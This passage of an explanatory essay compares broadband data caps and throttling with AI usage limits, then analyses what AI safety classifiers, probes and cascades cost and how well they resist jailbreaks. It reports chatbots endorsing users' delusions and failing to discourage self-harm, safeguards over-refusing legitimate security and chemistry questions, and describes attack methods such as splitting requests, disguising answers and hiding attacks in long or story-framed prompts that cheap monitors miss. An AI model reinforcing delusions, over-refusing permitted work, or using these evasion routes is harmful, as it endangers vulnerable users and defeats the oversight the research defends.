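The mobile companies said they did this to deal with heavy users, manage their networks or address congestion. Most of the home providers said their networks had no widespread congestion. They wanted the heaviest users to pay more, and most of those with caps had set them to affect at most the top 3% to 5% of customers. The GAO was relying on the companies' own statements, but the home providers' statement about congestion is fairly credible, because congestion would have been a convenient excuse for charging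 heavy users more.

Consumer groups told the GAO that charging more at busy times would target congestion better than a monthly cap, which counts data the same at any hour. The FCC replied that such prices might not let providers recover their costs, which come mostly from building the network.

Caps can also help light users if companies offer them cheaper plans with less data. The GAO found little of this in home broadband. Only two home providers offered a plan with an allowance near or below what the median household used, and the discounts were at most 20%. Home broadband also had less competition than mobile. About 54% of households lived in areas where more than two home providers offered a reasonable speed, whereas almost 98% of the population could choose from more than two mobile companies. Two people the GAO interviewed suspected that providers that also sold television wanted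 to make streaming more expensive.

A fixed data cap also affects more people as usage grows. In 2014, the top 15% of cable customers used more than 145 gigabytes a month, and the GAO cited a forecast that home data use would grow by 21.5% a year. At that rate, a customer using 145 gigabytes would pass a then-common 300-gigabyte cap in about four years, without the company having to announce a change.

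When the coronavirus pandemic moved work and school online in March 2020, Comcast, AT&T and other providers suspended their home data caps within days. Comcast later reported that its peak traffic had risen by about a third. A company that needed caps to keep its network running would be unlikely to have dropped them just as traffic surged. Political pressure explains the timing better than any change in the network. Comcast brought its cap back that July, raising it from 1 terabyte to 1.2. The networks coped with the extra traffic, although much of it came during the working day, when home connections had previously had spare capacity.

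### Slowing video around the clock

Mobile companies could more credibly claim to be short of capacity, because everyone near a mast shares the same radio spectrum. They also slowed, or throttled, video. Fortune (2019) reported that they had long said they might do so to avoid congestion.

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a phone app called Wehe. The researchers recorded the data that passed between a phone and a service such as YouTube or Netflix. When a user ran a test, the app sent the recording over the user's connection twice, once as recorded and once with every bit flipped. The second version had packets of the same size at the same intervals, but the carrier's equipment couldn't recognise it as YouTube. If the first version was consistently slower, the carrier was probably throttling YouTube.

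Between January 2018 and January 2019, about 126,000 people ran more than a million tests. The researchers had enough data to judge 144 internet providers and found throttling at 30 of them, including nearly every major US mobile carrier. The most common limit was 1.5 megabits per second, but in the researchers' own tests on the four largest US carriers, the connections could carry at least 20 megabits per second.

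They then compared busy hours, which they defined as 8 a.m. to midnight, with the rest of the night. They had tests from both periods for 71 combinations of a provider and an app. In 60 of these, they found no difference in how often throttling occurred, and four others had too few tests to tell. In the remaining seven, they detected throttling less often during busy hours, the opposite of what we would expect if providers throttled because of congestion. This is probably because a crowded network can be slower than the throttling limit, which makes the throttling impossible to detect.

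David Choffnes, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that overloads are "rare and fleeting" and that he would expect a reasonable policy to slow video only during them. Sprint disputed the findings, and AT&T denied treating services differently because of their content.

The Wehe data are strong evidence against the claim that carriers throttled video in response to congestion. Carriers may still have throttled it to limit the capacity they needed overall. If every phone receives lower-quality video all day, the evening peak is smaller too, and the carrier can build fewer masts.

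Other details in the paper point to price discrimination. Verizon sold one unlimited plan with DVD-quality video and another with high-definition video. AT&T let customers turn off its limit, and ViaSat, a satellite provider, had a more expensive plan that didn't limit video. Some of the throttling even wasted capacity. When the researchers streamed Netflix over Verizon, 23% of the data had to be resent, apparently because one part of Verizon's network sent it faster than the throttling equipment let it through.

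*Challenges in Net Neutrality Violation Detection* (2021) warns that comparing two streams is unreliable if the streams meet different amounts of congestion, and that replayed traffic can fill the connection in a way the real service would not. Li and colleagues reduced the first problem by pooling many tests, so that random congestion would affect both streams about equally. They also confirmed their results for the four big US carriers using phone plans they bought themselves. But they did not know which plan each volunteer had, so they couldn't measure how much of the throttling customers could have avoided by paying more.

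9to5Mac reported that Choffnes had received funding from Alphabet, which owns YouTube, and from the French telecoms regulator, and had done work for Verizon. He said none of them influenced the research.

### When metering makes sense

Charging for use may still be a good idea. In *Usage-Based Pricing and Demand for Residential Broadband*, Nevo, Turner and Williams (2016) estimated what households would give up if they had to pay for data. They used hourly records from about 55,000 customers of one provider, according to *Demand for residential broadband*, a summary of the paper by Microeconomic Insights. Some of the provider's plans had a monthly fee, a data allowance and a price for each gigabyte above the allowance.

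On such a plan, an extra gigabyte early in the month looks free, but it makes an extra charge later more likely. Its expected cost to the customer is roughly:

Price of a gigabyte above the allowance × chance of exceeding the allowance

If a household has a 25% chance of exceeding its data allowance and would then pay $2 per gigabyte, an extra gigabyte effectively costs it 50 cents. This cost, which economists call a shadow price, changes every day with the amount of data used and the number of days left in the billing cycle. The researchers could therefore observe the same household facing many different prices without the provider changing its plans.

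Households adjusted their data use to how much of their monthly allowance was left. Customers well below their allowance used about 10% more on the last day of the month than on the first day of the next, because extra data on the last day was free. Customers close to their allowance used about 20% less on the last day. These patterns match those predicted from the comparison between AI plans and health insurance.

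Nevo and colleagues then modelled many types of household, each with its own tastes, and found the mix that best fitted the data. They estimated that the average customer would pay only 36 cents a month for one more gigabyte of allowance, but valued the rest of their use far more. If data were free, the average household would use about 66 gigabytes a month, up from 48 under the existing plans, and the value it got beyond what it paid would rise from $85 to $165 a month. As a check, they used the model to predict use at a second provider that didn't charge for data. The predictions closely matched actual use in both 2012 and 2015, by which time use had roughly doubled.

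Charging for data therefore reduced use without leaving customers much worse off than they would have been under unlimited plans alone, because they cut back on what they valued least. Most of the gain went to the provider. Whether society as a whole benefited depended on the price of the unlimited plans, which the researchers assumed rather than derived from competition between providers.

*Usage-Based Pricing of Residential Broadband* (Malone, Turner and Williams), which used data on more than 75,000 customers, also found that usage-based pricing curbs the most extreme users. But cutting low-value traffic helps only if carrying it costs something. If an extra gigabyte at night costs the provider less than 36 cents, discouraging it wastes more value than it saves. *The Tragedy of the Last Mile* (Malone, Nevo and Williams, 2021) found that the best way to move use away from busy hours was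 to charge more at those hours and store copies of popular content close to customers.

Metering is easier to justify for AI during a chip shortage than it was for home broadband, where a download on an uncongested line takes nothing away from other users.

The uses that customers value least may also matter to other people. A 2012 study of households with data caps, cited by the GAO, suggested that people might skip automatic security updates to save data. An update may be worth very little to the person who skips it, but attackers can use an infected computer against others. An estimate based only on what customers would pay omits that harm. An AI customer who pays by usage could similarly save money by skipping a step that checks the model's work for errors, even if the mistakes would hurt other people.

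### A slow connection during a wildfire

In the summer of 2018, the Santa Clara County fire department in California sent a command vehicle to help fight the Mendocino Complex Fire, then the largest wildfire in the state's recorded history. The vehicle used a Verizon mobile connection to coordinate crews and equipment. The department's plan was nominally unlimited, but Verizon sharply slowed the connection once monthly data use passed a set threshold, which happened during the fire.

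Santa Clara County's fire chief, Anthony Bowden, said in a court declaration that Verizon had slowed his department's connection to about one two-hundredth of its previous speed. Verizon's staff confirmed the limit and told the department to move to a plan that cost more than twice as much. Full speed returned after the department upgraded. When the story came out, Verizon said its practice was to remove such limits in emergencies and that its customer support staff had made a mistake.

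Verizon presented this as an ordinary term of the plan, not as a protection for anyone. The limit depended only on the amount of data used, so it would have applied equally to someone watching films, and paying more removed it. Verizon had an exception for emergencies, but an employee had to recognise one and know what to do. A chatbot's usage limit can also cut someone off in the middle of an emergency, because it doesn't depend on what the conversation is about.

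### Free computing and cryptocurrency miners

Cloud companies often give away small amounts of computing to attract developers. Heroku, a Salesforce subsidiary that runs web applications for its customers, was well known for this. In August 2022 it announced that it would end its free plans that November, saying its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse. Its cheapest plan for running an application would then cost $5 a month.

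Services that build and test software had already had similar trouble. They run a developer's code on their own machines each time it changes, so anyone with a free account can run almost any program. Cryptocurrency miners used these accounts for mining, which takes a lot of computing to earn a little digital money but is profitable even on slow machines if somebody else pays for them. Travis CI restricted its free service in late 2020 and Docker withdrew free automated builds in 2021, and both blamed miners.

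GitLab chose a narrower remedy in May 2021. It required new free users to provide a payment card before they could run builds on GitLab's machines, but didn't charge the card. Users who ran builds on their own machines didn't need one.

In these cases, the harm from the abuse is its cost to the provider. Mining cryptocurrency on one's own computer is legal in most countries and harms nobody directly, but mining on a free account uses computing that the provider has to pay for. A company that wants to stop mining and a company that wants to save money would both restrict free accounts, exempt paying customers and ignore mining on people's own machines. The motive tests can't separate the two motives because they amount to the same goal. Fraud is partly different, since a criminal can also use a free account to host a fake bank website, which harms people outside the company.

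A company can make it harder for one person to open a thousand free accounts by requiring a payment card, which still leaves honest users with a free service. If it ends the free plan altogether, it has probably also decided that its honest free users cost more than they are worth.

AI companies have the same problem with people who open many free accounts to resell access. Most of the misuse that worries safety researchers doesn't create this problem. A request for help with a biological weapon uses roughly as much computing as a request of similar length about baking, so the cost of serving a request doesn't show how harmful it is.

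### Fees for taking data out

The large cloud companies let customers bring data in for free but charge them "egress fees" to take it out. Amazon's standard price has been about 9 cents a gigabyte for the first 10 terabytes a month, so taking out that much would cost around $900. The companies have defended the fees as a way to pay for their networks. Critics say the fees discourage customers from leaving.

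Cloud services send out much more data than they receive, so their inbound connections have plenty of spare capacity. This is an innocent explanation for why only inbound transfers are free, which otherwise looks suspicious.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published the final decision of its cloud market investigation in July 2025. It concluded that egress fees harm competition by making it harder for customers to switch providers or use several at once. The decision recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft a special status that would let it impose rules on them. Unlike the volunteers who tested Comcast and the mobile carriers, the authority can legally require companies to hand over internal documents and cost data.

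The EU's Data Act went further. Since January 2024, it has barred providers from charging departing customers more than the cost of the move, and from 12 January 2027 it bans all charges for leaving. Providers can still charge for transfers when a customer uses several clouds at the same time, but only at cost.

In early 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all stopped charging departing customers to transfer their data out, but kept charging other customers for routine transfers. The data travel over much the same connections in both cases, so cost does not explain the difference in price. Few customers ever leave completely, so the companies could make this concession at little cost while regulators were paying attention.

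### Carrying content and writing it

The comparison with AI fails because a network carries content that other people wrote. In the Comcast case, the FCC did not believe customers would attribute what they received through file-sharing programs to Comcast rather than to the people they were sharing with. A chatbot's replies, however, are written by the provider's own model. They can encourage a delusion or explain how to attack a computer, and only the provider can change the model. The difference isn't absolute, since the FCC also said network providers may block illegal content such as child pornography.

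Comcast and the mobile carriers said they were short of capacity, so limits that applied day and night were evidence against their explanation. But if an AI company says a limit protects users, a limit that never varies is consistent with that claim.

Secrecy is also harder to interpret in AI than in broadband. The FCC called a provider's willingness to tell customers what it is doing a "hallmark" of a reasonable practice. Comcast risked little beyond its customers' goodwill by explaining how it managed congestion, but an AI company that published exactly how its safeguards detect dangerous requests would help people get around them. It could still disclose that a limit exists, how often it applies and what it does to the service.

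Finally, Wehe's flipped-bit test has no equivalent for chatbots. Flipping a video's bits hid what it was while keeping the load on the network the same, but changing a question enough to hide its subject from a safety filter also changes what the model has to answer, and perhaps how long the answer is. Throttling also only delays a file, whereas a cheaper model writes a different reply, which may be less safe.

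## What safety checks cost to run

AI companies check what customers ask and what their models reply, and each check uses computing that could have produced more replies. A cap on conversation length can both save money and protect users, but a check for dangerous content protects users only at added cost. The measured cost of these checks is therefore evidence of how much cost affects which safeguards a company runs.

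Most of the published cost figures are for safeguard classifiers, smaller automated systems that look for dangerous content. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that get past the training. Some, called universal jailbreaks, work on most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. A classifier can stop a dangerous reply when the model fails to refuse.

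### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a pair of classifiers that guarded one of Anthropic's models. One checked the customer's input, and the other checked the reply as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through. The researchers trained both on artificial examples, which a model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

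An early version of the classifiers resisted attacks well but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For the next version, the researchers listed more permitted topics, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These classifiers blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without them. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of inference by 23.7%.

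The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The classifier looked only for chemical weapons. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

The published 23.7% increase in cost from the classifiers is an estimate based on list prices. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the average input had about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600. At the time, Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Haiku cost 80 cents per million input tokens. At those prices, the average exchange cost about 6.7 cents and the classifiers added about 1.6 cents, close to the published figure. Nearly all of the 1.6 cents came from processing the input a second time. By the same calculation, using Sonnet for both classifiers would have added about 89% to the cost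 of the exchange.

These figures assume full price for all input. If Sonnet and the classifiers both read the input from a cache at a tenth of the price, the overhead would fall to about 14%. If only Sonnet used a cache, the classifiers would cost more than the exchange they were checking.

Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate, so using Haiku to save money meant catching fewer attacks than a larger model would have. Better training seems to have more than made up for this, because the Haiku version did better than its predecessor on a sample of earlier attacks. However, the attackers had designed those attacks to beat the predecessor.

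### Reading the question and answer together

Attackers later got around the pair by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the question. It needed about 50% more computing than their own version of the earlier pair, because a Haiku-sized model now checked the replies as well as the questions.

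To test the exchange classifier, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a single method of getting answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced more than five answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Attackers found 13 such methods in 695,000 queries against the earlier pair of classifiers, and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate is about half the earlier one, but the difference could easily be luck, because the earlier rate would have produced only about four in 226,000 queries. The two systems also guarded different models. The better argument for the exchange classifier is that it can detect the connection between question and answer that the attackers were exploiting.

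The paper reports how often the exchange classifier flagged production traffic, so Anthropic evidently ran it on real requests despite the extra cost.

### Linear probes

A much cheaper check, the linear probe, reuses the numbers that the main model's layers produce for each token, which researchers call activations. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

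The x's are the activations, and the w's and b are constants that researchers find by training on examples labelled harmful or harmless. A high score means the activations resemble those for the harmful examples. The model has to produce the activations anyway, so the only extra work is multiplying and adding.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, which takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) takes about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

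The researchers made two changes to the usual way of training a probe. They averaged its score over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token couldn't set off an alarm. They also gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful, which left it free to score a harmless opening as harmless. Ordinary training would push the probe to treat that opening as suspicious, because each label describes a whole exchange even when only the end is harmful. On a fixed set of past attacks, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

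*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues that involved some of the same researchers, reported less favorable results for probes. A simple probe detected requests about biological weapons roughly as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. Retraining only the main model's last layer worked better, slightly outperforming a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computing. The study gave illustrative costs for these methods because the real ones would have revealed details of Anthropic's models. Its test attacks came from people who were trying to beat other systems, and a probe might do worse against someone attacking it directly.

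### Two-stage cascades

In a two-stage cascade, a cheap check screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive one c₂, and the cheap check escalates a fraction f of exchanges, then:

Expected cost per exchange = c₁ + f·c₂

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first check was a classifier that cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second check costs 1 unit (c₂ = 1), the expected cost is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, which is 57% less than running the second check on all traffic. The first check accounted for 77% of that remaining cost, so it offered the most room for further savings. In the January 2026 system, a linear probe replaced the classifier and escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so the expected cost is about 0.055.

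A newer model and better engineering also cut the computing needed for the check on escalated exchanges to about a third of what the original exchange classifier used. Multiplying a third by 0.055 gives a 55-fold reduction, but the paper reports about 40-fold. The inputs are rounded, and the formula ignores differences in length between the exchanges that the probe escalates and those it doesn't.

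| System | Computing (earlier pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. The saving relative to the earlier pair is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the total overhead at about 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 costs much more per token than the Sonnet model used for the 23.7% figure, so the same check adds a smaller percentage to its cost. The fall from 23.7% to 1% therefore exaggerates how much the checks themselves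 improved.

The 0.05% is the share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the system flagged in a month-long trial ending on 1 January 2026. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38 percentage points of a year earlier. The drop is about a third if the baseline is the 0.073% that the researchers measured for their own version of the earlier pair. Both of the systems in between refused less.

Outsiders spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. At the earlier pair's rate, the same number of queries would have turned up about four vulnerabilities, so the test is only weak evidence that the new system is safer. It is better evidence that Anthropic cut the cost drastically without making the system much easier to break.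 The people who tried for rewards were not the strongest attackers. They found no universal jailbreak for the first cascade, but experts outside the reward programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

In a cascade, an attack that gets past the cheap first check never reaches the expensive second one. If each check independently misses 5% of attacks, together they miss almost 10%. Anthropic reduces this risk by making its first check, the probe, easy to set off. Only about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe escalates ends in a refusal, so most false alarms use a little extra computing and the customer never sees them. When the second check runs, the final score combines its result with the probe's, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

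### Similar checks at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reached much the same design for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that checking every request with a model as capable as the one being guarded could double serving costs. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as such a model. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlapped. Since the probe costs almost nothing, the formula implies that the cascade passed about 2% of requests to Flash.

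The probe that the researchers selected had an overall error rate of 2.6%, close to Flash's 2.0%. But it missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, while Flash missed 21%. This gap barely affects the overall rate, which weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The researchers chose that weighting because attacks are very rare and they wanted to almost never block an ordinary user.

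The simplest probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Training a more complex probe on long prompts cut the miss rate to about 1%, but the training cost 22 times as much. The researchers instead designed a probe that looks for the most suspicious short passage. It missed 3% of these attacks after training only on short prompts. Google DeepMind has since used the findings to put probes into Gemini.

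OpenAI also runs a check that uses much more computing. Its Safety Reasoner reads a written policy and reasons about how it applies before labelling a text, which makes the policy easy to change but adds reasoning tokens to every check. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that this took up to 16% of total computing in some launches. If the total covers only the model's replies and the checks, a 16% share adds about 19% to the computing used for the replies, not far below the overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers.

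OpenAI limits the expense of running its Safety Reasoner by using small, fast classifiers to pick out text about biology or self-harm for it to review. In some cases OpenAI runs the review while the user is reading the reply, which shortens the wait but may let harmful text appear before the system intervenes.

Reasoning doesn't always make a check more accurate. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to apply several policies to the same text and get every label right. The Safety Reasoner succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 46% for the larger of two safety models that OpenAI released publicly. But according to the report, an ordinary classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat the public models, so the cheaper check may be better for a well-understood danger.

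By July 2026, OpenAI was also using classifiers that read a model's activations. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) lists them among the safeguards for Sol and Terra, the two more expensive models in the GPT-5.6 family, but not for Luna, the cheapest. These classifiers usually add very little to the cost of each reply, so saving money on replies probably doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI may have judged Luna less dangerous, or decided that building and testing a separate classifier for it was not worth the effort.

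### How cost shapes the choice of safeguards

Cost has kept some safeguards from being used on all traffic. Sharma and colleagues made reasonable computing cost a design requirement from the start, alongside resistance to jailbreaks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later wrote that the overhead and refusals of that 2025 system had limited its use in practice. OpenAI says its reasoning checks are hard to run on all content. In each case the company could have paid for more checking, but chose a cheaper design or checked less of the traffic.

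Cost pressure has also produced better safeguards. Because separate classifiers were expensive, researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had a reason to study probes, which are cheap enough to run on every token. If a company checks all its traffic, attackers have no unchecked traffic to exploit. A company could reasonably hesitate to add a check that raises its costs by 24%, but it would find it harder to justify leaving out one that raises them by 1%.

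Such checks can still become expensive if they escalate too much traffic. The 5.5% escalation rate is for one set of dangers in general traffic. If a company added nine similar cascades for other dangers, each escalating a different 5.5% of traffic to its own classifier, more than half of all exchanges would go through an expensive check. Screening would also cost more for customers in some fields. If the probe escalated half of a chemistry company's requests, screening them would cost about nine times the average.

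Safeguards also cost money to build and test, regardless of how much traffic they later screen. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A company with hundreds of millions of users can spread such costs over far more replies than a small competitor can.

Running an expensive safety check lowers a company's income, which suggests that the company has a motive besides saving money. It is harder to tell why a company cuts back on checks. OpenAI says it often launches models with strict policies and uses a lot of computing to apply them, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. If it also reduced the computing, the reason could be that the risks were smaller than it had feared or that it wanted the chips for something else.

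### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A false refusal costs the provider almost nothing in computing, but it wastes the user's time and may leave them without help they needed. If each false refusal is assumed to cost a user $2, then at the 2025 rates, false refusals cost an average of 0.76 cents per exchange, and running the classifiers on the 2025 estimate's 6.7-cent exchange costs 1.6 cents. With 0.05% of requests refused and a 1% overhead, both costs are far lower, but users bear the larger share, at 0.10 cents per exchange compared with 0.07 cents for computing.

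Competition discourages providers from cutting their computing bills with a cheap check that refuses too much, because users can switch to another company. Google DeepMind's heavy weighting of false alarms suggests that providers take the risk of losing users seriously.

Some users also have legitimate requests flagged or refused more often than the average suggests. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more for questions about chemistry than for general traffic. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary requests but 14% of legitimate questions about computer security. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of the ordinary requests and 7% of the security questions. Security staff often need to ask how an attack works to stop it, so their questions look like an attacker's.

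OpenAI said that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. It acknowledged that they would also hinder some legitimate users, who could retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

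## Experiments on whether cheaper service is less safe

A provider can also save money in ways that change the model's replies, by keeping conversations short, letting the model reason less before it answers, or serving a smaller or compressed model. Researchers have run controlled tests of all three, usually for reasons unrelated to price.

### Accuracy over several turns

When Microsoft capped its Bing chatbot at five turns in 2023, it said that long chats could confuse the model. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested the related idea that models do worse when a user explains a task bit by bit. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, arithmetic, summarising and similar work, and split each one into pieces. An arithmetic problem about making snowballs, for example, became a vague opening question followed by four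 messages with the details. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same models each task in a single message, once in its original wording and once as a list of the pieces. They tested 15 models and ran every combination ten times, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

Models' scores fell by an average of 39% when the task was split into pieces and sent over several turns. When the pieces were listed in one message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording of the task explains little of the loss.

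Laban and colleagues defined a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its scores across the ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Over several turns, aptitude fell by 16% but unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the problem, but they tended to guess at missing details, commit to an answer too early and build on their own mistakes.

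Only a cap of one turn would have prevented this. In a smaller experiment, the researchers divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable with just two pieces, and adding more made little difference.

A cap might still help by accident if it makes users start again and write out the whole task. GPT-4o scored 59% when it received the pieces of a task over several turns and 77% when a final message repeated them all. It scored 91% when it received the same list of pieces with no earlier conversation. However, users could get the same benefit without a cap by opening a new conversation and writing out the task themselves.

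Later work suggests that training can fix much of the problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models do worse because they misread what users want, not because they lose ability. Their method for reducing these misreadings recovered much of the lost performance. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models still do worse when a task is spread over several turns. The team trained small open models to answer such tasks as they would if given the whole task in one message. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

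All of these experiments measured correct answers, and a model that gives a wrong sum is not necessarily one that encourages a delusion.

### Long conversations with vulnerable users

The most realistic test of harm to users uses real transcripts. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, for example through delusional thinking. They selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages. After each user message, they gave a model the real conversation so far and asked it to reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, professing romantic feelings or discouraging self-harm.

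The researchers then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation included before each stretch. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the short history and 41.1% with 350 extra messages. Part of such an increase could come from the model copying earlier bad replies. After adjusting for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, Moore and colleagues still found that 100 extra messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and inappropriate relationship behaviour by about 6. The effects on flattery and on helping with harm were too small to distinguish from zero.

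Longer histories therefore made replies less safe, but most of the failures also happened with short histories. If a ten-turn cap had removed the entire effect of the extra messages, it would have prevented 11.1 of the 41.1 points, or about 27% of the failures.

That estimate could be too low. The users wrote their messages after long exchanges with a chatbot, and those exchanges may have deepened their delusions. The test keeps the users' messages fixed, so it can't measure how they would have felt if the conversation had ended much earlier. The estimate could also be too high, because a user who reaches a cap can continue in a new conversation.

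The failure rates also don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose these stretches for their harmful replies. Of the original replies, most of which GPT-4o wrote, 86% showed delusional behaviour. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, 50% of its replies did. GPT-5.1's scoring is also imperfect. In earlier work, the scoring method matched human judgements 78% of the time.

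Simulated users let researchers control what the user says and when. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues ran 4,200 16-turn conversations, each between a model playing a distressed person and one of six chatbots. They paired each conversation in which the person was delusional with one in which the same person was equally distressed but not delusional. The distress grew in stages, and in the last four turns the person expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or someone else.

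When the person had no delusion, every chatbot confirmed delusional ideas in fewer than 6% of its replies. When the person had one, the rate stayed below 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, but rose to 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and to between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models. Delusions also made some models up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the person towards help. The choice of chatbot predicted failure better than anything else the researchers measured.

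A five-turn cap would have ended all of these conversations before the person mentioned harm, but only because the researchers scheduled that mention for turn 13. *Lost in Delusion* borrowed some of its safety measures from an earlier test, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which puts requests for help with harmful plans in turns 10 to 12. A real user may mention suicide in the first message. If the user would have mentioned it later, a cap also removes a good model's chance to respond well.

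For a delusion that develops over weeks, the number of days a user talks to a model may matter more than the length of any one conversation. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) simulated 30 days of contact between 15 models and a user in the early stages of psychosis, whose delusions were partly about the AI itself. The models' behavior over time followed four patterns, each harmful in a different way. Someone who returns every day could go the whole month without reaching a cap on the length of a single conversation. A daily limit would reduce their total exposure but would not stop them from returning the next day.

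Computing costs also limit these experiments, so researchers know least about the very long conversations that most worry clinicians. Moore and colleagues kept their main test to 20 messages partly because longer histories cost significantly more to run. *AI Psychosis* (2026), which simulated conversations with users modelled on real Reddit posters, stopped at 34 turns partly for the same reason. Laban and colleagues' short conversations, by contrast, cost about $5,000 in total, or roughly 2.5 cents each.

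### Reasoning effort

Reducing reasoning saves far more money than shortening conversations. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, using 1,000 fewer reasoning tokens in each reply would save $2 over a fifty-turn conversation. Splitting the same conversation into ten short ones would save 11 cents with caching.

The main evidence that this saving can make a model less safe comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with prompts designed to make them misbehave. The researchers varied how much computing the models could use for reasoning, but did not train them to resist the attacks or tell them what kind to expect. More reasoning made the models more resistant to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the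 attacks' success rate fell towards zero, although some attacks kept working.

A company that lowers the default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in its coding tool Claude Code, may therefore make its model easier to attack. The size of the effect depends on the model and the attack, and o1-preview is now more than two years old.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same benefit when they forced open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, to reason for longer. But when attackers could see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

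Simple probability shows how this could happen. Suppose each 1,000 tokens of reasoning has a 1% chance of containing something dangerous, independently of the rest. The chance that n thousand tokens contain at least one dangerous passage is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 1% for 1,000 tokens and about 18% for 20,000. A model that reasons at length and then correctly refuses has still leaked the information if the user can read its reasoning. Providers can avoid this by hiding the reasoning or checking it before showing it.

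The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on how the company trained the model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds the most protection to models that are already robust, for example because their training included attacks. Model size did not explain the pattern. If this holds for commercial models, a company can't make up for poor safety training by letting a cheap model reason for longer, and it gives up more protection when it cuts reasoning in a well-trained model than in a poorly trained one.

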